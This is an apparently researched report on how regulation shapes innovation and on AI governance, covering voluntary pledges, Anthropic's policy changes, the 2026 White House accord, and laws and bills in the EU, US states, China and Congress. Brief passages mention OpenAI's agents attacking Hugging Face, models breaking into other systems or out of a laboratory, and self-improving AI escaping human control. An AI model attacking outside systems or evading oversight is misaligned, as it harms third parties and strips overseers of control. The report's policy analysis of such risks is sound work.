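Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used a mathematical model of how firms grow to estimate the effect of France's labor rules on the whole economy. They put the loss at 5.7% of French innovation, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. This is the least certain part of the study, because nobody has observed France without the rules. In a summary for general readers, they stress that the estimate leaves out any benefits to workers, and that the rules could still be worthwhile if society values job security very highly.

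The French rules discouraged only minor inventions. A firm that expects extra costs at 50 employees gains little from an invention that would take it to 51, but it can still gain from one that would take it to 200. Rules that apply above a set amount of compute, as some duties in the EU's AI Act do, could have a similar effect. A developer just over the threshold would take on all the extra duties for a slightly better model, so it would have a reason either to stay below the threshold or to go far above it. Going far above it would produce the kind of jump in capability that people who worry about overhang want to avoid.

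The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, seems to have had a much larger effect on smartphone apps. It required developers to get people's permission before using their data to target advertisements, and to let them see, correct and erase that data. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the loss of about a third of the available apps to GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Because a count of apps weights popular and rarely used apps equally, they also modelled what apps are worth to users. They concluded that in the long run GDPR reduces both the use of apps and the benefit people get from them by about a third.

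The evidence for these losses is weaker than the French evidence. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and probably overestimated how many apps the law drove out. A good control group would be hard to find, because the Play Store is a worldwide market and GDPR covers developers anywhere who offer apps to people in the EU. But without one, the estimate may include apps that developers or Google would have removed anyway.

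GDPR also made the remaining apps less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the same research. Janßen and colleagues did not put a value on this added privacy, so their figures don't show whether it outweighed the losses GDPR caused.

### When approval gets easier

Licensing AI models would resemble how the FDA regulates medical devices. The riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical evidence. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, approval cost about $75 million on average. Medium-risk devices need only clearance, for which a company shows that its device is essentially equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance cost about $24 million and delayed sales by ten months. Makers of the simplest devices generally just have to register.

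The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lighter level of regulation. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared types that the agency moved with similar types that it left where they were, and with types that it moved only years later.

| Outcome | From approval to clearance (12 device types) | From clearance to registration (dozens of device types) |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by at least 140% | Up by about 62%, but not clearly so in his preferred comparison |
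| Firms new to the field | From about 0.1 to 0.7 a year per device type | Up 72%, counting firms that filed patents |
| Price of procedures using the device | Little change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm to patients | No consistent change, possibly more hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61–71%, deaths probably down too |

The increases after the move to clearance look enormous partly because the starting numbers were small. Each of these device types had attracted about eight patents a year and about one new firm a decade. Still, Rogers found the same pattern with several comparison groups, and the groups had not been diverging before the changes.

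After the move to clearance, companies with the least experience of FDA procedures submitted about 850% more devices, while the most experienced submitted about 50% more. This supports Le Pogam's complaint that strict rules protect established companies. The $75 million cost of approval might matter less for frontier AI than for medical devices, since a company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably afford it. A ten-month delay could matter more, because a device sells for decades while companies often release new frontier models only months apart.

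It can also take years to relax a rule that has become unnecessary. The FDA took nearly a decade to move soft contact lenses to the lighter level of regulation, finishing in 1994. Rogers links the change to a later patent worth about $930 million.

More surprisingly, Rogers found that serious injuries fell when devices moved from clearance to registration. He thinks clearance had given companies a defence in court, because they could say they had followed federal rules. Without that defence, a faulty product could cost them more, so they took more care. Safety improved most at large companies, which cannot escape damages as easily by going bankrupt. Safety did not improve after a later round of changes in 2015, by which time companies had already lost the defence.

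The move from full approval to clearance is more relevant to frontier AI, but its effect on safety is unclear. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* described the injury figures in an earlier version of Rogers's paper as mixed and somewhat noisy, which is unsurprising with only a dozen device types. The FDA had also picked types it thought would stay safe under lighter rules, so Rogers's results can't show what would happen if it relaxed the rules for a randomly chosen device, let alone for the most dangerous ones.

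Rogers also found that lighter rules worked better for older technologies. He estimated that moving a device type from approval to clearance tended to make it safer if the type was more than about 30 years old, and more dangerous if it was younger. For moves from clearance to registration, the threshold was about 63 years. These ages are rough, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that engineers need time to learn how a product fails. AI companies replace frontier models long before anyone has that much experience with them. Rogers's evidence therefore supports strict review of new models more than it supports relying on the courts to keep them safe. Lawsuits would also do little to deter the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

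### Ways round a ban

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but scientists normally destroy an embryo to obtain them. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines but refused it for new ones. Private donors and state governments could still fund research on new lines, so the policy restricted federal funding without banning the research.

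In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) compared stem-cell research with work on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both fields took off in 1998 after American breakthroughs, but only stem-cell research faced the new limits. They compared the number of American and foreign papers that cited the founding work in each field. American stem-cell research ran 35–40% below the level they would have expected without the limits. The gap was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 they could no longer detect a clear gap.

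Scientists recovered by finding other funding and partners. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the work physically separate from anything the federal government funded. Only researchers at elite universities caught up almost completely. Papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

The timing makes it hard to blame the policy for the whole decline. American research was already about 51% short in 2001, but Bush announced the limits only that August, and papers usually take at least six months to appear. A disputed election and a freeze on grant applications had left scientists unsure what rules to expect, and that uncertainty may have caused much of the early shortfall. Citations are also an imperfect measure of research, and would miss work that started from entirely new ideas. Britain, Israel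 and several Asian countries were expanding their own research at the time, so part of the American shortfall may reflect growth abroad, as with the founders who moved next door.

Italy's block on ChatGPT was even easier to get round. On 1 April 2023 the data protection authority blocked the chatbot, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train it. Three weeks later Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the output of Italian programmers had fallen by about 50% in the first two working days after the block. That figure covers only software releases by people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. About 2.4% of them released something on a typical day, and the block cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of output showed no clear change.

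Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 people who share code on GitHub. They compared Italians with Austrians, French and Spaniards over the four working days before the block and the four after it. The block had no significant effect on how much people produced overall, although Italians resolved fewer of the problems that users had reported in their software. Less experienced programmers did slightly better. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from roughly 23%, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Beginners may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, or it may have distracted them.

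Four days is too short to reveal much about a lasting ban, and Italians could still use rival chatbots and GitHub's coding assistant. Many also looked for ways to keep using ChatGPT. On the first working day, searches for VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale. Over the week, about 9% more people than expected used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not observe how many people reached ChatGPT through these tools.

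The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The block probably influenced OpenAI more than it influenced Italian programmers, because individuals could get round it but OpenAI could not openly do business in Italy without satisfying the authority. This is a reason for a government to have the power to stop a product, even if it seldom expects to keep it off the market for long.

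### Slowed, redirected or stopped

The studies suggest that rules usually slow innovation and change its direction. French firms made fewer small inventions, app developers released fewer apps, but less intrusive ones, and inventors did much less work on devices that needed full approval. Of the two bans, one moved activity to private donors and foreign laboratories, and the other moved it to VPNs.

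Full approval of medical devices seems to have held back innovation more than either ban did, and for longer, because a company could not sell a device to Americans without that approval. Stem-cell scientists and Italian programmers had other options. The effect of a measure depends more on the options it leaves people than on whether it is called a rule or a ban, and the same would be true of a halt to AI development.

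American stem-cell research recovered within about six years, but for roughly three years it ran at half the expected level or less. The shortfall resulted from a limit on only one source of funding, and the research itself remained legal. A similar shortfall in AI could last long enough for a rival to take the lead, which is a problem for anyone who wants one country to stop alone.

The American scientists' recovery is weaker evidence against a halt joined by all the leading countries, because foreign laboratories helped them recover and such a halt would remove that help. None of these five studies examines a worldwide halt in any field. Economists would also struggle to measure the effects of one, because there would be no country left for comparison. They could compare AI with another technology, as Furman and colleagues did with RNA interference, but it is hard to think of one that resembles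 AI closely enough.

The studies also measure lost innovation far better than harm avoided. Only Rogers counted injuries, and deaths were so rare in his data, at about one every five years for each device type that moved to registration, that he could not estimate the change in them precisely. A rule's effect on catastrophes is much harder to measure. Suppose a rule halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without one would rise from about 90% to 95%, so a decade without one would provide almost no evidence about whether the rule had worked. It would be much easier to count the products that companies had failed to release in that time.

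## Ethical principles and voluntary commitments in AI

Economists can study a law's effects by comparing companies before and after it takes effect, or companies it covers with those it doesn't. Norms and promises are harder to study because companies choose which ones to adopt. A careful company may sign a pledge that describes what it already does, and the pledge can then appear to have caused its behavior.

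### Principles that nearly everyone could sign

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute and its guests drew up 23 principles for AI at an invitation-only conference at Asilomar. One is that development teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another is that systems designed to improve themselves recursively should be subject to strict safety and control measures. Hassabis and Musk both signed the principles, and their companies now compete to build the most capable models.

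*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) places the principles in the history of such meetings. Many organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA returned there 25 years later and agreed that its method no longer suited new technologies, partly because commercial interests had given scientists conflicts of interest. Berg warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominated a field, "it will simply be too late", and by 2017 companies already led much of AI research. Blue and Hogan conclude that the principles helped the industry control its own rules, and note that critics such as Gebru and Bender were absent.

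Their complaint about industry control fits the 2017 meeting better than it fits the institute today, because the institute now campaigns for licences and a ban on superintelligence. The biologists at the 1975 conference had given up experiments of their own, but nobody at the 2017 meeting had stopped any work, so a vague agreement required no sacrifice from the participants.

In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena published a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, about a fifth of them from private companies. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Definitions of the shared principles also varied between documents, as did recommendations for putting them into practice.

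A year earlier, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a professional code changes what software developers decide. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short descriptions of ethical problems at work. Some participants first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of participants who had not seen it on any of the eleven problems.

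That result is fairly weak evidence against norms in general. The decisions were hypothetical, and a sample of this size could miss a small effect. A doctor's code also works through years of training, scrutiny from colleagues and the threat of losing a licence, none of which were part of the experiment. The result does suggest that publishing a code and asking engineers to read it achieves little. More recent research has mostly examined companies, which decide what their engineers build.

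### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and mark AI-made images and sound. They intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

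*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scores companies on the eight commitments with 30 yes-or-no questions, using evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%.

The companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. The average score for marking AI-made images and sound was 92%, but half the companies made no models that produced either and mostly passed by default. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a clear arrangement for sharing private information about their models with the government.

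The companies did worst on protecting models from theft, with eleven scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one is possible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two out of three. This weakness supports Christiano's warning about late pauses and stolen models.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. The wording was also so loose that the two people scoring the companies initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. For example, they had to decide for themselves what counted as "protecting children".

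A high score also does not show that signing the commitments changed a company's behavior. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. The study measures how well companies documented their compliance, but it has no comparison with companies that did not sign, so it cannot show what the signatories would have done without signing.

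Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each kind of company, and let the public check whether companies keep them.

### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence meets those recommendations only in part. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino lists:

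- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else.

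The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It allows for governments to turn its measures into law later. The leaders of Microsoft, Palantir and the chipmaker AMD came to the White House meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reported.

The outside auditor is an improvement on 2023, when nobody was assigned to check compliance. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method, so one company could choose a stricter auditor than another and both would still comply. The auditor reports to the company's board, and nothing in Mascellino's list requires the company to publish the findings, so outsiders may find this accord harder to score than the 2023 commitments.

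The four layers also never require a company to stop training a model. They require it to fix problems, which might mean pausing if a problem is serious enough, but the company would decide whether to pause. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu, whereas Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### Promises to stop

Some companies had gone further on their own. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. If a model became capable of helping somebody make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would need stronger protections against misuse and theft. If it could not put the necessary protections in place, it would pause development and deployment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted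 similar frameworks.

The policy had at least one practical effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for its newest models, including programs that block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the if-then commitments with pushing it to develop these safeguards. This is the company's own account, but it is more specific than most claims about voluntary promises because the policy named the safeguards before Anthropic built them. Anthropic also says they came at a reasonable cost, so this case does not show what the company would do if safety were very expensive.

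On 24 February 2026, before reaching the more demanding levels, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the commitment to pause.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, with an exception if rivals lack similar safeguards | No promise to pause |
| Security against theft by governments | A future commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
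| Research ability that first triggers extra duties | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model can fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Longer-term safety plans | Stricter levels, largely undefined | Published goals that are not firm commitments |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular series | Every three to six months |

Anthropic gave three main reasons. The danger levels had proved hard to recognise. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

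Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the US government had prioritised growth and competition instead. Some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had found that protecting a model against the most capable governments was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

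These reasons all involved competition. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This resembles the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where neither company will slow down alone.

Critics think the same logic creates a vicious cycle. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* argues that looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments again. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, add that a pause would have been a believable warning to governments because it was costly, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable will not have the same effect while the company carries on. They also argue that a company which thinks only collective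 action can work should campaign harder for regulation.

Even so, Williams and Freund ended up more favourable to the change than they had expected. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In the policy's first version, the clause applied only in an extreme emergency. In the second, from October 2024, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund think an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it would not keep. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a danger level, since admitting it could trigger a pause.

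That is a good argument for candour, but accepting it means conceding a lot to people who want a halt. If the promise was never likely to hold, for more than two years people who relied on it had less protection than they thought. Anthropic can change the new policy too, and had revised it three times by the end of May.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors. Seven outside experts graded nine companies. Anthropic did best, with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

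The grades warrant some caution. The institute campaigns for a moratorium, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement on superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Mistral, a French company that lets people download its models, complained that the method penalises open models. Neither objection affects the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

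### The race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can raise standards as well as lower them, and calls this the "race to the top". He uses the term for showing that a responsible practice is possible and then giving rivals a reason to copy it, not for building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media have a similar effect, though less often.

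The spread of safety frameworks supports him. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of Anthropic's, and some companies built similar filters to block requests about biological weapons. Legislators then drew on these frameworks. California, New York and the EU have begun to require frontier developers to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. A voluntary practice can therefore give lawmakers a tested model and show that compliance is affordable. The NIH's guidelines likewise built on what scientists had agreed at Asilomar.

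Legislators mainly copied the duty to write and publish a framework, not the promise to pause. Laws also influence voluntary commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so some of the apparent competition to raise standards may be preparation for the law.

The frameworks also vary in how much they could restrain the companies. According to the index, OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers, it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and xAI has no procedure linking a failed threshold to a release decision.

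Amodei's mechanism should work best for practices that recruits notice and rivals can easily copy, such as filters against weapons requests. It is less suited to a long pause, because rivals may gain more by carrying on than by matching it. Companies can also copy each other's loopholes. Anthropic widened its escape clause in 2024, and OpenAI added a similar exception the next year. This order doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic, but it is what one would expect if weaker standards also spread.

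Amodei also admits that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead makes the whole field move faster. Whether Anthropic has reduced the total risk depends on which effect is larger, and nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without Anthropic.

AI companies have both loosened and upheld their voluntary limits on military work. Between 2024 and 2026, according to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped their earlier bans on military uses. Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. This is probably the clearest case of an AI company accepting a large loss to keep its own rule. But when reporters asked Amodei about the model's possible part in a strike that reportedly killed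 around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used it. A company can enforce limits on how its product is used only if it can find out what its customers are doing.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and calls the company "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute.

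The Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a competitive advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment (*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026). Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

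The charge about the pause is accurate, but the statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is less fair, because Anthropic announced the February change and published a long explanation. "Quietly" better describes the 2024 footnote. On the charge of racing, Anthropic said later in November that it had delayed training its next model.

The statement also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". This is close to what Amodei describes, since the race to the top depends on recruits and customers preferring a company with a reputation for responsibility. That reputation can be both a way to change the industry, as he sees it, and a way to gain money and power, as his critics do. Its value to anyone else depends on whether the company keeps its promises when they become expensive, and the pause commitment was the most expensive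 one Anthropic had made.

Some of the critics had also judged Anthropic better than its competitors. David Krueger, one of the seven experts on the panel that ranked it first in July, signed the statement in November. Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the institute that published the ranking, signed it too. These positions are consistent if even the most careful company falls well short of safe. The race to the top rewards a company with recruits and customers for being better than its rivals, but it does not guarantee that any of them is safe enough.

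The signatories agree much less about what to do instead. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. The statement urges people to reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power but proposes neither a law nor a halt.

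## AI laws in force and proposed

A company that drops a promise to pause may lose recruits and customers, but it breaks no law. Binding rules for frontier developers are recent, and they differ mainly in whether they let a government require disclosure, require testing, block a release, or stop a training run. Most of the law in force deals with disclosure and testing. The European Union and China can also keep a model off their markets, but no AI law in force gives officials a clear power to stop training.

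### Europe's rules for models and uses

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has regulated general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Anyone who offers one in the EU must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), reduce the risks found, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

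The European Commission can fine developers who break these rules and can require them to restrict or withdraw a model. It gained those powers only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began, so it could not yet punish breaches when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July.

The Act bans some uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and, with a few exceptions, reading the emotions of workers or pupils. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide revenue. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have also covered apps that make fake nude images of real people. These rules address many of the harms that Bender and her colleagues worry about, but they don't limit how capable a model may become.

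Most rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review. Companies had argued that they couldn't comply while the technical standards were unfinished. Their complaint was reasonable, but the delay shows that legislators can postpone a law's requirements by more than a year after passing it. The amendment left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

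### American states start with disclosure

California's first frontier AI bill was much tougher than its current law. Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) describes SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, as the first US bill aimed specifically at extreme risks from frontier models. It would have made developers liable for "critical harms" and required them to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

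Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It sets no limit on how risky a model can be, so each company chooses its own standard, and the state can penalise the company for not meeting it.

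New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too.

Amodei defends starting with disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules could easily have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would produce the evidence for better laws later. By June 2026 he thought that stage was over, and wanted mandatory testing and government power to block releases, as with aircraft. This sequence is a sensible answer to the Collingridge dilemma if legislators pass the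 stricter law in time.

### China requires approval before launch

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. A chatbot that could influence public opinion, in practice nearly any popular one, needs a security assessment and government registration before it launches. By March 2025, officials had registered 346 services.

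Much of the assessment concerns political content. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably. The company must also show that the model refuses most questions on a separate forbidden list without refusing too many harmless ones. The rules exempt research and models that a company uses only internally.

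This is a form of licensing, and Chinese companies have built competitive models under it. People who favour rules without a halt can fairly cite it as evidence that requiring approval before release need not stop an industry. It is much weaker evidence that such rules protect against powerful agents, because a model could pass a test of its political answers and still break out of a laboratory computer.

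| Law | Who it covers | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers offering such models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Documentation, plus testing and incident reports for the largest models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission able to fine since August 2026 |
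| California, SB 53 | Developers using over 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026, but the state is suing OpenAI under older laws |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | Due to start in January 2027 |
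| China, generative AI measures | Services open to the public in mainland China | Assessment and registration before launch | Suspension of the service, with fines under other laws | Routine, through the register |

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just reaches California's threshold, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The European maximum would cost a company with $10 billion in revenue about $300 million, which is harder to treat as a business expense.

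### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI. In 2025 Congress considered banning states from regulating AI at all, to spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states, but the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. As of December 2026, Congress has three serious bills before it, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

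The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the original version, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have required companies to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) reports that it would also have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That wording covers training as well as release, but only in an emergency. Obernolte has not sponsored the revised bill.

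Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both this bill and the FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent organisations.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy have published it as a discussion draft, and Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capability or how much goes into developing them.

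Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If a leading developer's compute doubles every six months, as assumed earlier, that compute would grow eightfold in those 18 months. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They face no penalty if they don't.

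A bill sponsored by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI until Congress passed comprehensive rules. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Lawyers could argue for years over whether that definition covers a model that proves theorems better than any mathematician but fails at some ordinary jobs.

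All of these bills will have difficulty getting enough votes. After the November elections Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 more votes in the House to override him. In September he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

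### What Amodei wants in a law

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for federal legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises them, and the table compares them with the three bills.

| Amodei's principle | Closest match in the bills |
|---|---|
| Companies assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally | SAFE requires testing before internal use. FRONTIER, as introduced, required plans for severe risks |
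| Independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models | All three, though only SAFE has the government do the testing |
| Independent evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's | SAFE, with government evaluators |
| A waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to develop its successors | No fixed period in any bill. SAFE would let CAISI require human oversight and limit the rate of progress |
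| Safety thresholds that a company must meet before its models advance further | SAFE's standards and limits on growth come closest |

Lau and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act would also require companies to disclose their use of recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Officials would then know how quickly the process was moving, but these requirements would not slow it.

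SAFE's approach to self-improvement is more flexible than a waiting period. CAISI could demand so much human involvement that fully automated AI research became illegal, or it could set a limit that hardly affected anyone. A fixed number of days is cruder but much harder to weaken quietly. Amodei's waiting period is also partly flexible, since an agency could extend it.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks even Amodei's plan is too weak. He told TechCrunch that nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The waiting period alone may not prevent this, because a company could do a lot of automated research with the new model once the wait was over. The fifth principle could be a stronger restraint, but only if officials set demanding thresholds, and the essay leaves that choice to them.

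Critics also doubt that Anthropic will campaign for these principles. In October it circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if the model was foreseeably about to cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to seek a court order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The law firm adds that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale.

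An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's draft AI safety bill followed a framework it published in June. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, at first called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He was more critical after Amodei's November essay, complaining that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it included none of the essay's sensible measures.

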